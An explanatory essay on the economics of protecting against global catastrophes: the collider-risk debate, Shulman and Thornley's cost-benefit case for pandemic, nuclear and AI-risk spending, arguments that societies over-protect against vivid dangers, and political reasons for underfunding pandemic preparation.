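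*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta 2008) summarises the good reasons physicists had to dismiss the idea. A strangelet would probably carry a positive charge and so repel other nuclei. Cosmic rays have also been causing energetic collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Kapusta, a nuclear theorist, knew of no professional physicist who was truly worried.

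Posner assumed that the research was worth $250m a year and calculated that the collider would bring a net benefit of about $400m over ten years if nothing went wrong. He put the chance of destroying the Earth at 1 in 10 million a year and the loss at $600tn. The expected loss is therefore $60m a year, or about $500m over the ten years at a 3% discount rate, which turns the net benefit into a net cost of $100m.

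Parson shows how easily this result changes. If the research is worth $200m a year instead of $250m, the collider isn't worth building even without the risk. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 500 million a year, as a team at the European laboratory CERN estimated, the expected loss falls to $10m and the collider passes. But ordinary values of life would make the loss 40 to 100 times larger, so the expected loss would be $400m to $1bn even at that chance of disaster, enough to cancel the whole benefit.

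The CERN figure was also an upper limit on the risk rather than an estimate, and the true risk may well be zero. But the limit is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Some physicists pointed out that a strangelet created on the Moon's surface might break up in a second collision before it could grow, in which case the Moon's survival would be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003), a physicist at Cambridge, argued that the physicists were far too easily satisfied. The CERN team called the collider safe with a risk limit of 1 in 50 million over its planned ten years. With 6 billion people alive, a risk at that limit would mean an average of 120 deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. A committee at Brookhaven had described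 a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

Kent then worked out what limit would match existing safety rules. British guidelines on nuclear waste set a limit of one in a million a year for accidents that would typically kill a handful of people. A global catastrophe would kill about a billion times as many, so the equivalent limit is about 1 in 10^15 a year. Kent also estimated that 10^17 people might live over the next billion years. Including them tightens the limit to 1 in 10^22.

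Some people objected that Kent had ignored the benefits of research. He replied that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already allows for them, since people would refuse that bargain whatever the collider might discover. But he conceded that a limit of 1 in 10^15 might be too strict once the benefits count. A cost-benefit analysis suggests that it is too strict. At $10 million a life, a risk of that size to everyone alive has an expected cost of about $60 a year. With Posner's other figures, the collider would break even at a risk of about 1 in 1.3 billion a year, nearly a million times Kent's limit. But if the analyst also counts 10^17 future people at $10 million each, a risk of 1 in 10^15 has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, and the collider fails the cost-benefit test.

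Others proposed accepting any artificial risk smaller than the natural chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent found this unconvincing because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse the deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

Posner wanted Congress to consider creating a federal board to review research in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid projects that put human survival at undue risk. Such a board would have to choose which of these limits to apply, and that choice would matter more than refining the physics any further.

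### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* contains the most thorough calculation for government spending. Unlike Posner, they estimate how much a particular set of measures would reduce the risk. Their analysis is narrower than a full test because they count only American lives, to show that the measures are worth funding even for a government that cares only about Americans.

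They take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of a global catastrophe (here, an event that kills at least 5 billion people). If the risk is the same every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

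The proposed measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, arms control and research on AI safety. They also include a national network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, which would cost about $122bn over the decade. Other biological measures would cost about $177bn, and Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10bn each for measures against nuclear and AI risks. The total is about $320bn, which they round up to $400bn.

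Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives on average across 330 million people. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27tn. They then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets no benefit until the end of the decade. Ten years of discounting at 7% reduces the benefit to $646bn, still well above $400bn. About 80% of it, or $517bn, goes to Americans who are already alive.

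Most of these choices make the package look worse than it probably is. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which brings the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. If they also use the Department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio is just over 20. But the result depends heavily on the assumed reduction. If the package achieves only a fifth of the assumed 0.1 points, it fails the test with either set of values.

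| Reduction in the decade's risk | Benefit at $7m a life, 7% discount rate | Benefit at $11.8m a life, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | about $3.2tn (8 times the cost) | about $8tn (20 times) |
| 0.1 points | $646bn (1.6 times) | about $1.6tn (4 times) |
| 0.02 points | about $129bn (0.3 times) | about $322bn (0.8 times) |

The result is also closer under a test that values years of healthy life. American health researchers often use a threshold of $50,000 for each year. Shulman and Thornley argue that inflation and economic growth since the 1990s justify at least $100,000. At that threshold, the cautious version of the package is worth $412bn and barely passes. At $50,000 it would be worth half that and fail, although they think many of the individual measures would still pass. Counting foreigners makes a much larger difference, since reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points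 saves at least 5 million lives worldwide, at a cost of $80,000 each.

Part of the argument doesn't need a forecast of an unprecedented event, because it uses the cost of COVID-19 and the frequency of past pandemics. One estimate put the cost to the United States at $16tn, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32bn a year. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, so to achieve that reduction the measures would have to prevent about one in five of them. The biological measures, which make up over nine-tenths of the package, would cost about $30bn a year, slightly less than the benefit. By comparison, the United States spent about $3bn on biosecurity in 2019.

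### Why they do not count every future life

Some philosophers would add a much larger benefit. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with making humanity's distant future go well, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley don't think governments should base policy on this argument.

Their main objection is that it demands too much of people now alive. If the future is worth that much, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice today. A government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would soon remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley also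 think it would be wrong to impose these burdens on people who reject the reasons for them.

They add that the extra spending would achieve little, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already approve the best measures against extinction, and those measures often leave less risk for later ones to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys humanity's future. The combined risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance would cut the combined risk by 0.5 percentage points, and so would a monitoring network that halves the second. But if a government has already built the network, safer research would cut the risk by only another 0.25 points.

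Refuges are an exception because they do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A well-stocked shelter could let a small group survive and later rebuild civilisation, but it would save only a tiny fraction of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would justify funding refuges by counting what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of their moral commitments, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65bn a year on it.

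Counting benefits of this kind has some precedent. When the US Justice Department assessed rules on access for disabled people, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Future generations would not have to pay for the refuges. This answers the objection, sometimes raised by economists, that a person who cares about others should also count the costs those others bear, which would cancel out the benefits. Charities could not easily replace the government, since many people will contribute only if they know that others will too.

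Shulman and Thornley offer the $5 figure as an illustration, and it may be too high or too low. They cite a survey in which only 23% of respondents at first judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% among people prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those also asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Opinions clearly can change, but agreeing with a statement in a survey is much easier than paying a tax.

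Longtermists could therefore campaign to make people care more about the future, but Shulman and Thornley want them to promise not to push governments beyond what citizens are willing to pay. Without that promise, others might reasonably fear that longtermists would use public money for goals the public doesn't share, and might refuse to cooperate with them.

### Smaller countries, separate measures and voters

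Ord raised several objections to an earlier version of the chapter in a public online exchange with Thornley. He agreed that the interests of people alive today justify substantial spending, but doubted that they justify enough.

Ord pointed out that the calculation works much less well outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and its government uses a value of life that he put at about a fifth of the American figure. The benefit to Britain is therefore about 25 times smaller. Dividing the right-hand column of the table by 25 gives a benefit of about $64bn for a reduction of 0.1 points and $322bn for 0.5 points. Both are less than $400bn, so Britain should refuse to pay that much.

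Thornley replied that several countries could share the cost. Ord doubted that they would, because international agreements are hard to reach even when every country would gain. He added that a case for protection is weaker if it relies on such agreements. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, as a counterexample. According to an analysis by Cass Sunstein, the United States stood to gain from the restrictions even if it acted alone, and gained more when others joined. This is encouraging for measures that the United States would fund anyway, but it gives little reason to expect agreement on measures that no country would fund alone.

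Ord next objected that a government should judge the measures one by one. Suppose half of the $400bn reduces the risk by 0.08 points and the other half by only 0.02. The whole package is worth $646bn and passes. But the second half costs $200bn and is worth only $129bn, so the government should buy just the first half. Thornley accepted the point but replied that each measure would plausibly pass if the assumptions were less cautious.

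The cheapest measures pass more easily when each measure is judged separately. Using the cautious values, the AI measures, at up to $10bn, would be worth buying if they reduced the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000, while the monitoring network would have to reduce it by about 1 in 5,300. But separate tests can mislead, because the value of safer research depends on whether the network already exists. Martin and Pindyck (2014) make a similar point about whole catastrophes in *Averting Catastrophes*, warning against assessing each policy in isolation. A careful official would start with the best measure and then test each addition given what the government had already bought.

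Ord also warned that officials distrust large spending decisions that depend on speculative estimates. Thornley answered that an unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is a fair defence of using rough numbers, but nobody has shown that this estimate is unbiased.

Ord's last practical objection was that cost-benefit analysis may influence civil servants who make routine decisions but has little effect on politicians, and that many voters find it boring or even repellent. Thornley replied that the analysis is meant to determine which measures governments should fund, and that campaigners can use whatever honest arguments work best to get those measures adopted. Ord said that in that case they didn't disagree much. But if better analysis doesn't persuade anyone in power, the lack of it is unlikely to be the main reason for under-investment.

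### Whether concern for the future goes too far

The two disagreed more strongly about longtermism. Ord denied that taking future people seriously commits anyone to extreme sacrifices. Most people accept that foreigners matter as much as their fellow citizens, but they don't conclude that a government may impoverish its own population to help them. A longtermist can accept a similar limit on what one generation must give up for others. People may also have reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on counting future lives, such as a duty not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations.

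Ord's own proposals are fairly modest. He estimated that the world spends less than a thousandth of 1% of its output on existential risk, and suggested raising this at least a hundredfold, with 1% as a possible long-term target. He noted that $400bn was about 2% of a year's American output. Thornley pointed out that the package would spread that sum over ten years, or about 0.2% a year. As a share of output, Ord's long-term target is therefore about five times the package's annual cost.

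Thornley agreed that some arguments for longtermism don't demand too much, but he objected that officials can't use them to decide where to stop. They need to know how much risk a measure must remove for each $1bn it costs. Cost-benefit analysis gives them a figure, which a general duty to future generations doesn't, but the figure is only as reliable as the estimates of risk and effectiveness used to calculate it.

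They also disagreed about democracy. Ord argued that elected leaders may act on moral grounds before the public agrees, as some did in ending slavery. Thornley had no objection to leaders or campaigners who try to change people's minds. He objected to policies whose cost exceeds what citizens would willingly pay by both a large multiple and a large absolute amount. A wasteful $10m safety rule would not be undemocratic in this sense, but halving everyone's income for a tiny reduction in risk would be. Few if any longtermists propose anything like that, so in practice the disagreement is about the wide range of policies between these two examples.

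### What evidence would settle the dispute

Most of the argument depends on the assumption that the package would reduce the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. With the cautious values, the package breaks even if it reduces that risk by about 0.062 points, or a thirtieth of the total. If a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, it needs a reduction of only about 0.025 points. Shulman and Thornley defend their assumption by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in every 1,000 of them. Many people will find this plausible, but imagining these worlds only makes the assumption easier to understand and doesn't provide evidence for it.

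The result also depends on the initial risk. If Ord's probabilities are ten times too high and the measures remove the same proportion of the danger, the 0.1-point reduction becomes 0.01 and the package fails on both sets of values. The more optimistic 0.5-point reduction would become 0.05, which passes only with the higher value of life and the lower discount rate. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the risk may be lower this decade than in later ones.

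Researchers could not confirm a fall from 1.85% to 1.75% by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, so they would have to test the steps by which each measure is supposed to work. For example, they could find out whether wastewater monitoring detects ordinary outbreaks early enough for officials to act, or whether better training reduces accidental laboratory leaks. For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley admit that experts disagree even about the likely effects of the measures they list. Finding a large effect on common outbreaks would strengthen the case for most of the package's spending, but the nuclear and AI measures would need separate evidence.

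## The view that societies also over-protect

In the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States raised its yearly spending on domestic counterterrorism from about $25bn to about $100bn. A committee of the National Research Council reported in 2010 that it had found no method at the Department of Homeland Security good enough to support decisions about that money. Some critics of public spending think overspending on protection is at least as common as under-investment. They find that governments often spend far more on frightening dangers than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend. If fear causes the excess, a cost test helps to correct it, and loosening the test to get more protection against pandemics or AI would also allow a lot of waste.

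### Wealth and trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the most ambitious version of this argument in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He contrasted two ways of dealing with danger. Under anticipation, a society tries to predict and prevent each danger before anyone is hurt. Under resilience, it builds a general ability to cope with trouble, recover from it and learn from it.

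Wildavsky favoured resilience because nobody can tell in advance which conceivable dangers will turn out to be real. A society that tries to prevent them all will spend most of its money preventing things that would never have happened. Wealth, knowledge and good hospitals also help against dangers that nobody predicted, which is one reason earthquakes usually kill far fewer people in rich countries than similar ones do in poor countries.

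He also thought that people learn most of what they know about safety from small mistakes. A regulator who forbids anything until its makers prove it safe prevents both those mistakes and the learning that comes from them. The same activity often brings both danger and safety. Jogging, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall.

If wealth protects people, expensive precautions can cause deaths. Suppose every $50m of lost income leads to one extra death, through worse housing, food and medical care. A rule that costs $1bn and saves 15 lives would then cause 20 deaths. The true figure is hard to estimate because illness also makes people poorer, so a simple comparison of rich and poor people will exaggerate how many lives money saves.

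Trial and error works only when people survive the error, notice it quickly and can still change course. Wildavsky himself accepted anticipation for dangers that are likely and well understood. Climate change meets these conditions poorly because warming lags far behind emissions, and extinction doesn't meet them at all. Pandemics are a mixed case, because vaccine research and spare hospital capacity help against diseases nobody has predicted. AI engineers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, and delay has its own drawbacks, but it isn't clear how much of what they learn will apply to stronger systems.

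### Probability neglect

Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) gives a psychological reason to expect overspending. When a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. Sunstein calls this probability neglect.

In one of the experiments he relies on, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a $20 penalty or a painful electric shock. People would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the typical answers were $7 and $10. So when the risk was 99 times as large, people would pay 18 times as much if only money was at stake, but less than one and a half times as much if they were picturing pain. The payments were hypothetical and the stakes small, so the experiment shows how the mistake works but doesn't measure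 how much it affects a national budget.

Elected officials who respond to the public's fears will make the same mistake with public money. *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Schneier 2011) quotes a paper in which the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart accuse American security officials of this mistake. They say that officials focus on worst cases and add probabilities that they should multiply. For example, suppose terrorists must obtain nuclear material, build a bomb and deliver it, and each step has a 10% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. The plot then has a 0.1% chance of success, but an official who adds the probabilities will get 30%.

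Sunstein sees cost-benefit analysis as a partial cure for over-protection, because it makes officials write down how likely the danger is and consider the harm the precaution itself might do. The analysis only helps if officials act on the result.

### The price of a year of life

If societies divided their safety budgets sensibly, the last dollar spent on each danger would buy about the same amount of safety. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published American cost estimates for 587 measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10bn for each year of life saved.

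| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved | Years of life saved for $10m |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 | about 526 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 | about 208 |
| Control of toxins | $2,800,000 | about 4 |
| All measures | $42,000 | about 238 |

One example from a follow-up study of 185 measures is the control of radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. The NCPA, an American think tank, reports that these controls cost $2.8m a year and save at most one life a decade, or $5.4m for each year of life saved. According to the study, the country could have saved about twice as many years of life by spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures.

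These figures are weaker evidence of over-protection than they appear, however. Tengs and colleagues counted any strategy that reduces the chance of premature death as an intervention, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling later pointed out that the government had never adopted many of the most expensive toxin controls. If regulators considered an expensive measure and rejected it, that is evidence of restraint. The ratio also leaves out the benefits of preventing nonfatal illnesses and protecting rivers and wildlife, which are among the main purposes of controlling pollution.

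Even so, these objections can't easily explain why the median for toxins is nearly 150 times the median for medicine. The gap supports the view that societies spend safety money inconsistently. It doesn't show that they spend too much in total, because the best use of money taken from an expensive toxin control might be another kind of protection. Shulman and Thornley's package against global catastrophes costs about $97,000 for each year of healthy life on its most cautious assumptions. That is over twice the overall median from the 1990s, before adjusting for inflation, but only about a thirtieth of the median for toxins.

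### How many attacks would justify the spending

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied a break-even analysis to the $75bn a year that the United States had added to counterterrorism spending since 2001. They asked how many attacks a year would have to occur without any protection for the extra money to be worth spending. This number is the annual cost divided by the product of the loss from one attack and the share of the risk that the spending removes.

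They generously assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public already removed 45% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 50%. They also left out about $50bn a year in costs such as time spent in airport queues.

| Type of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100m | 1,500 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500m | 300 a year |
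| London bombings, 2005 | $5bn | 30 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200bn | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1tn | 1 every 7 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5tn | 1 every 33 years |

Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases in the 12 years after the 2001 attacks in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States, killing 19 people in total. The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank, later valued each death from terrorism at about $15 million, roughly twice the usual figure at the time. At that value, domestic counterterrorism spending would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost. Islamist terrorists had killed about five people a year since 2001, and far-right and racist terrorists seven or eight.

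A low death toll could mean that the threat was small or that the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart address this by looking at the plots. Most were small, and the ambitious ones were far beyond the plotters' abilities. There were also few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures took effect. Some suspects received short sentences on minor charges, and none of them appeared in a later terrorism case. This evidence is fairly persuasive about bombings and shootings, where there are enough cases to study.

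The argument is much less persuasive about nuclear terrorism, which could reverse the result. Martin and Pindyck cite the political scientist Graham Allison's estimate that the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack is about 7% a year. If the bomb would cost $5tn and the extra spending halves the risk, the benefit is $175bn a year, well above the $75bn cost. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the benefit is $2.5bn, far less than the cost. Mueller and Stewart think such an attack very unlikely. Much of the money also went on things like airport screening, which would do little to stop a nuclear bomb, so it would be odd to credit the whole budget with halving that risk.

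Testing each programme separately avoids some of this difficulty. The FBI spent about $3bn a year on counterterrorism. If this spending removed 90% of the risk, it would break even by stopping one attack like that of September 2001 every 60 years, which many people would find plausible. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much, but Mueller and Stewart judged that they barely reduced the risk. Hardened cockpit doors looked clearly worthwhile. Applying the test would therefore have moved money between counterterrorism programmes rather than abolished counterterrorism. In a separate article, Mueller and Stewart argue that officials who skip this analysis act immorally, because the wasted money could have saved lives elsewhere.

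### When closing reactors costs lives

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan gradually stopped all its reactors and Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity. Nuclear regulators use cost tests for safety equipment, but the shutdowns were political decisions about whether to run the plants at all.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used 2010–2019 data on German power plants to train a model that predicts each plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They ran the model with and without the nuclear closures and found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated the social cost at €3bn to €8bn a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

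The published range is lower than the one in an early draft, which the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported as $12.2bn a year. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, puts total premature deaths much higher, at 24,000. All these figures depend on a model of what coal plants would have burned if the reactors had stayed open.

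By the same break-even method, if a serious accident would cost €500bn, the closures would have to prevent one every 60 to 170 years to justify a cost of €3bn to €8bn a year. By 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years and had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the eight reactors that Germany closed in 2011 would have had one about every 900 years. Germany's reactors may have been safer than average, which would further weaken the case for closing them. The closures also avoided some of the cost and risk of storing nuclear waste, but Deschenes notes in *Out of phase* (2022) that this benefit is hard to measure.

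In Japan, the harm came mainly through prices. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that electricity became more expensive as imported fuel replaced nuclear power. People used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. By their estimate, these deaths outnumbered those from the accident. Closing the other reactors could not undo the accident, however, so the relevant comparison is with the deaths that future accidents would have caused, weighted by their probability.

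In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, especially if they remember Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. The closures also increased carbon emissions, so a precaution against nuclear catastrophe slightly worsened climate change.

### Several catastrophes at once

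Martin and Pindyck show that a society could also over-protect itself, even without fear or miscalculation, by testing each danger separately. They explain why with an example in which two disasters will certainly strike at some future date, each halving consumption. If society does nothing, consumption is 1 today and a quarter of that later. It can prevent either disaster by giving up a fixed share of its consumption, both now and later.

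Martin and Pindyck set relative risk aversion, η, at 2, so a period with consumption C contributes −1/C to welfare. Doing nothing gives −1 for today and −4 for later, or −5 in all. Society could give up 40% of its consumption to prevent either disaster alone and be no worse off than if it did nothing. To prevent both, it could give up 60%, rather than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate figures, because each sacrifice leaves people poorer and makes the next one hurt more.

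Now suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Each passes a separate test, since 40% is more than 35%.

| Disasters prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society does best by preventing one catastrophe and accepting the other. Once it has paid to prevent the first, preventing the second would cost 35% of what remains but be worth a third of it.

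The example also supports more protection. If only one of the disasters existed, preventing it would be worth 33% of consumption. The second disaster raises that value to 40%, because people expect to be poorer and so value each unit of consumption more. An analyst who studies one danger in isolation will therefore undervalue protection against it.

In their full model, disasters strike at random and can recur. If w is the largest share of consumption that society would give up to prevent a disaster, the welfare benefit of preventing it is (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1. Replacing w with the share that prevention actually takes gives the welfare cost. Benefits measured this way add up across disasters, but costs multiply. After preventing a first disaster with benefit B, society should therefore prevent a second only if the ratio of benefit to cost is above 1 + B. For example, if η is 2 and society would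 give up half its consumption to prevent the first disaster, B is 1, so the benefit of preventing the second must be more than twice the cost.

This can produce odd choices. Suppose preventing one disaster is worth 50% of consumption and costs a third, while preventing either of two others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If society could afford to prevent only one, it should choose the first. But its best plan overall is to prevent the other two and not the first, so an official who starts with the best single project will choose wrongly. The same problem arises with many small disasters. If preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should prevent only 17 when η is 2 and only six when η is 4.

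Martin and Pindyck give an example of seven real dangers, using figures they call speculative. If η, which measures risk aversion, is 2, society should accept only earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. If η is 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe and accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Greater risk aversion gives more weight to a rare but very severe loss, and they assumed that a climate catastrophe would take about 20% of output.

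If η is 1, the problem disappears and separate tests give the right answer. At higher values, it matters only when the total sums are large. Shulman and Thornley's package is small by itself, but it would need a higher ratio of benefit to cost if society had already prevented large losses elsewhere. On Martin and Pindyck's figures, a society that had prevented climate catastrophe, floods, storms and earthquakes should require further protection to be worth about 1.2 times its cost if η is 2, and 2.5 times if η is 4. The cautious version of the package is worth 1.6 times its cost, so it would qualify if η is 2 but not if η is 4. The version Shulman and Thornley consider realistic would qualify in both cases.

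The seven-danger example covers only complete prevention of each danger, but the model also allows for partial protection. Halving the chance of a disaster is worth more than half as much as eliminating it. For example, if η is 2 and complete prevention is worth 50% of consumption, halving the chance is worth 33%. Martin and Pindyck add that preventing the death of a given share of the population is worth at least five times as much as preventing an equal percentage fall in consumption. Their result is therefore a reason to compare dangers with each other, but not, in general, to spend less on the worst of them.

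### Vivid dangers and unprecedented ones

People can picture both terrorism and nuclear accidents, and in both cases spending or closures followed a dramatic event. All this evidence is consistent with the view that societies neglect unprecedented catastrophes. The same habit of mind may produce both over-protection and neglect, since Sunstein's account also implies that people will treat the risk of an improbable danger as zero when nothing brings it to mind.

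A rough comparison shows how a country could over-protect against one risk while under-protecting against another. Suppose that, without protection, the United States would suffer an attack like that of September 2001 every 20 years, each costing $200bn. The expected loss would be $10bn a year, and the country was spending about $100bn a year on counterterrorism. Shulman and Thornley's figures for pandemics like COVID-19 imply an expected loss of $160bn a year, against biosecurity spending of about $3bn. The country was therefore spending $10 for each dollar of expected loss from terrorism and 2 cents for each dollar from pandemics. The comparison ignores nuclear terrorism and how much good the spending did, but these factors would have to make a huge difference to close a gap of about 500 times.

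Better data could distinguish general over-protection from a bias towards vivid dangers. Researchers would need a list of dangers chosen regardless of how much people worry about them, including some that have never happened. For each danger, they would need yearly spending, an estimate of how much safety another dollar would buy, and the date and news coverage of the last major event. If societies over-protect in general, another dollar would buy little safety against most serious dangers, including those that have never happened. If societies respond to vividness, another dollar would buy little soon after a disaster, more as memories faded, and the most for dangers that have never happened.

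The existing studies can't answer the question. Tengs and colleagues sorted measures by type and did not record how vivid each danger was. Research on terrorism and nuclear power covers dangers that already had a reputation for causing overreaction. Neither body of research includes an unprecedented catastrophe for comparison.

Researchers would also have to separate the fear a disaster causes from the information it provides. After September 2001, it was reasonable to think large attacks were more likely than before, so some of the extra spending was a sensible response. Near misses could help to separate the two effects. Experts may learn nearly as much from a laboratory leak that infects nobody, or a reactor fault that operators catch in time, as from a real accident, but near misses attract much less attention. If budgets rise after accidents but not after equally informative near misses,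 that would be good evidence that vividness drives the spending.

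## The view that politics is to blame, with evidence from pandemics

COVID-19 killed millions of people and closed schools and businesses in almost every country. Societies spent some money on protection afterwards, but far less than the economists and expert panels who studied the question recommended. This counts against the idea that societies spend heavily on protection after a frightening disaster. It doesn't surprise people who hold the fourth view, who think protection can easily pass a cost-benefit analysis and still go unfunded because the politicians who would have to fund it gain so little from doing so.

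Posner, Shulman and Thornley also think governments buy less protection than a cost-benefit analysis would justify, so the disagreement is mostly about the remedy. Economists can supply good analysis if that is what governments lack, but if politicians would ignore it, reformers should spend their time on elections, budget rules and treaties instead.

### Dangers that nobody remembers

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) gives a general account of why societies neglect rare catastrophes. Wiener is a legal scholar at Duke University who worked on environmental policy under the first President Bush and President Clinton, according to a lecture summary from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also titled *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each have a reason to take too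 much, until they ruin it. Societies sometimes learn to prevent this because fishermen can see the catch shrinking each year, but they can't learn in this way from a catastrophe that has never happened.

Wiener names three causes of neglect. One is the "unavailability heuristic", the habit of treating a danger as negligible when no example comes to mind, which is the reverse of the overreaction to terrorism. Wiener therefore expects experts to worry more than the public about very rare catastrophes, even though the public often fears familiar dangers more than experts do.

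"Mass numbing" means that people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. Suppose 100 million taxpayers would each accept a $10 tax to save 1,000 lives and a $20 tax to save a million. They would pay $1 million a life in the smaller disaster and $2,000 a life in the larger one. A politician who followed their wishes exactly would spend 500 times less per life on protecting them against the larger disaster.

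The third cause, "underdeterrence", is that the people who might start a catastrophe have too little financial reason to prevent it. Courts normally discourage carelessness by making careless people pay for the damage, but nobody can pay more than they own. A laboratory worth $100m might have a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of leaking a virus that would do $10tn of damage. The expected loss to the world is $100m a year, but the owners can lose only the laboratory, so their own expected loss is $1,000 a year. If better ventilation would halve the risk and cost $50,000 a year, it would be worth $50m a year to the world but only $500 to the owners, so they would refuse to buy it.

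All of this is compatible with cost-benefit analysis. Wiener wants careful analysis before any precaution, partly because some precautions create catastrophic risks of their own. He thinks the best reason to act early is people's inability to learn from experience, rather than their uncertainty.

Pandemics only partly fit this account. No one has lived through an engineered plague that killed billions, but most people remember COVID-19. If the lack of a remembered example were the main obstacle, spending on preparation should have risen sharply after 2020 and stayed high.

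### Who gains when someone pays

In his May 2026 Australian Treasury lecture on extinction, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh puts more weight on incentives than on psychology. He states that society gains more from a little extra effort to reduce a risk than whoever pays for it does. He writes this as MSB(M) > MPB(M), where M is the effort, MSB is the marginal social benefit and MPB is the marginal private benefit.

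In Leigh's model, protection can slow the growth of dangerous capability, for example if companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for pieces of deadly viruses, or it can build up defences, for example by testing wastewater for new diseases. Profits and military advantage encourage people to build capability, while the benefits of defences go largely to rivals, foreigners and people not yet born.

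Vaccines give a rough idea of how large the gap can be between what manufacturers earn and what their capacity is worth to society. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, note that COVID-19 vaccines sold for between $6 and $40 a course. In early 2021, the capacity to make one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society. Manufacturers therefore received at most a percent or two of the value of producing faster. Governments had good reasons to keep prices down during the emergency, but companies will take those low prices into account when deciding whether to build spare factories for the next pandemic.

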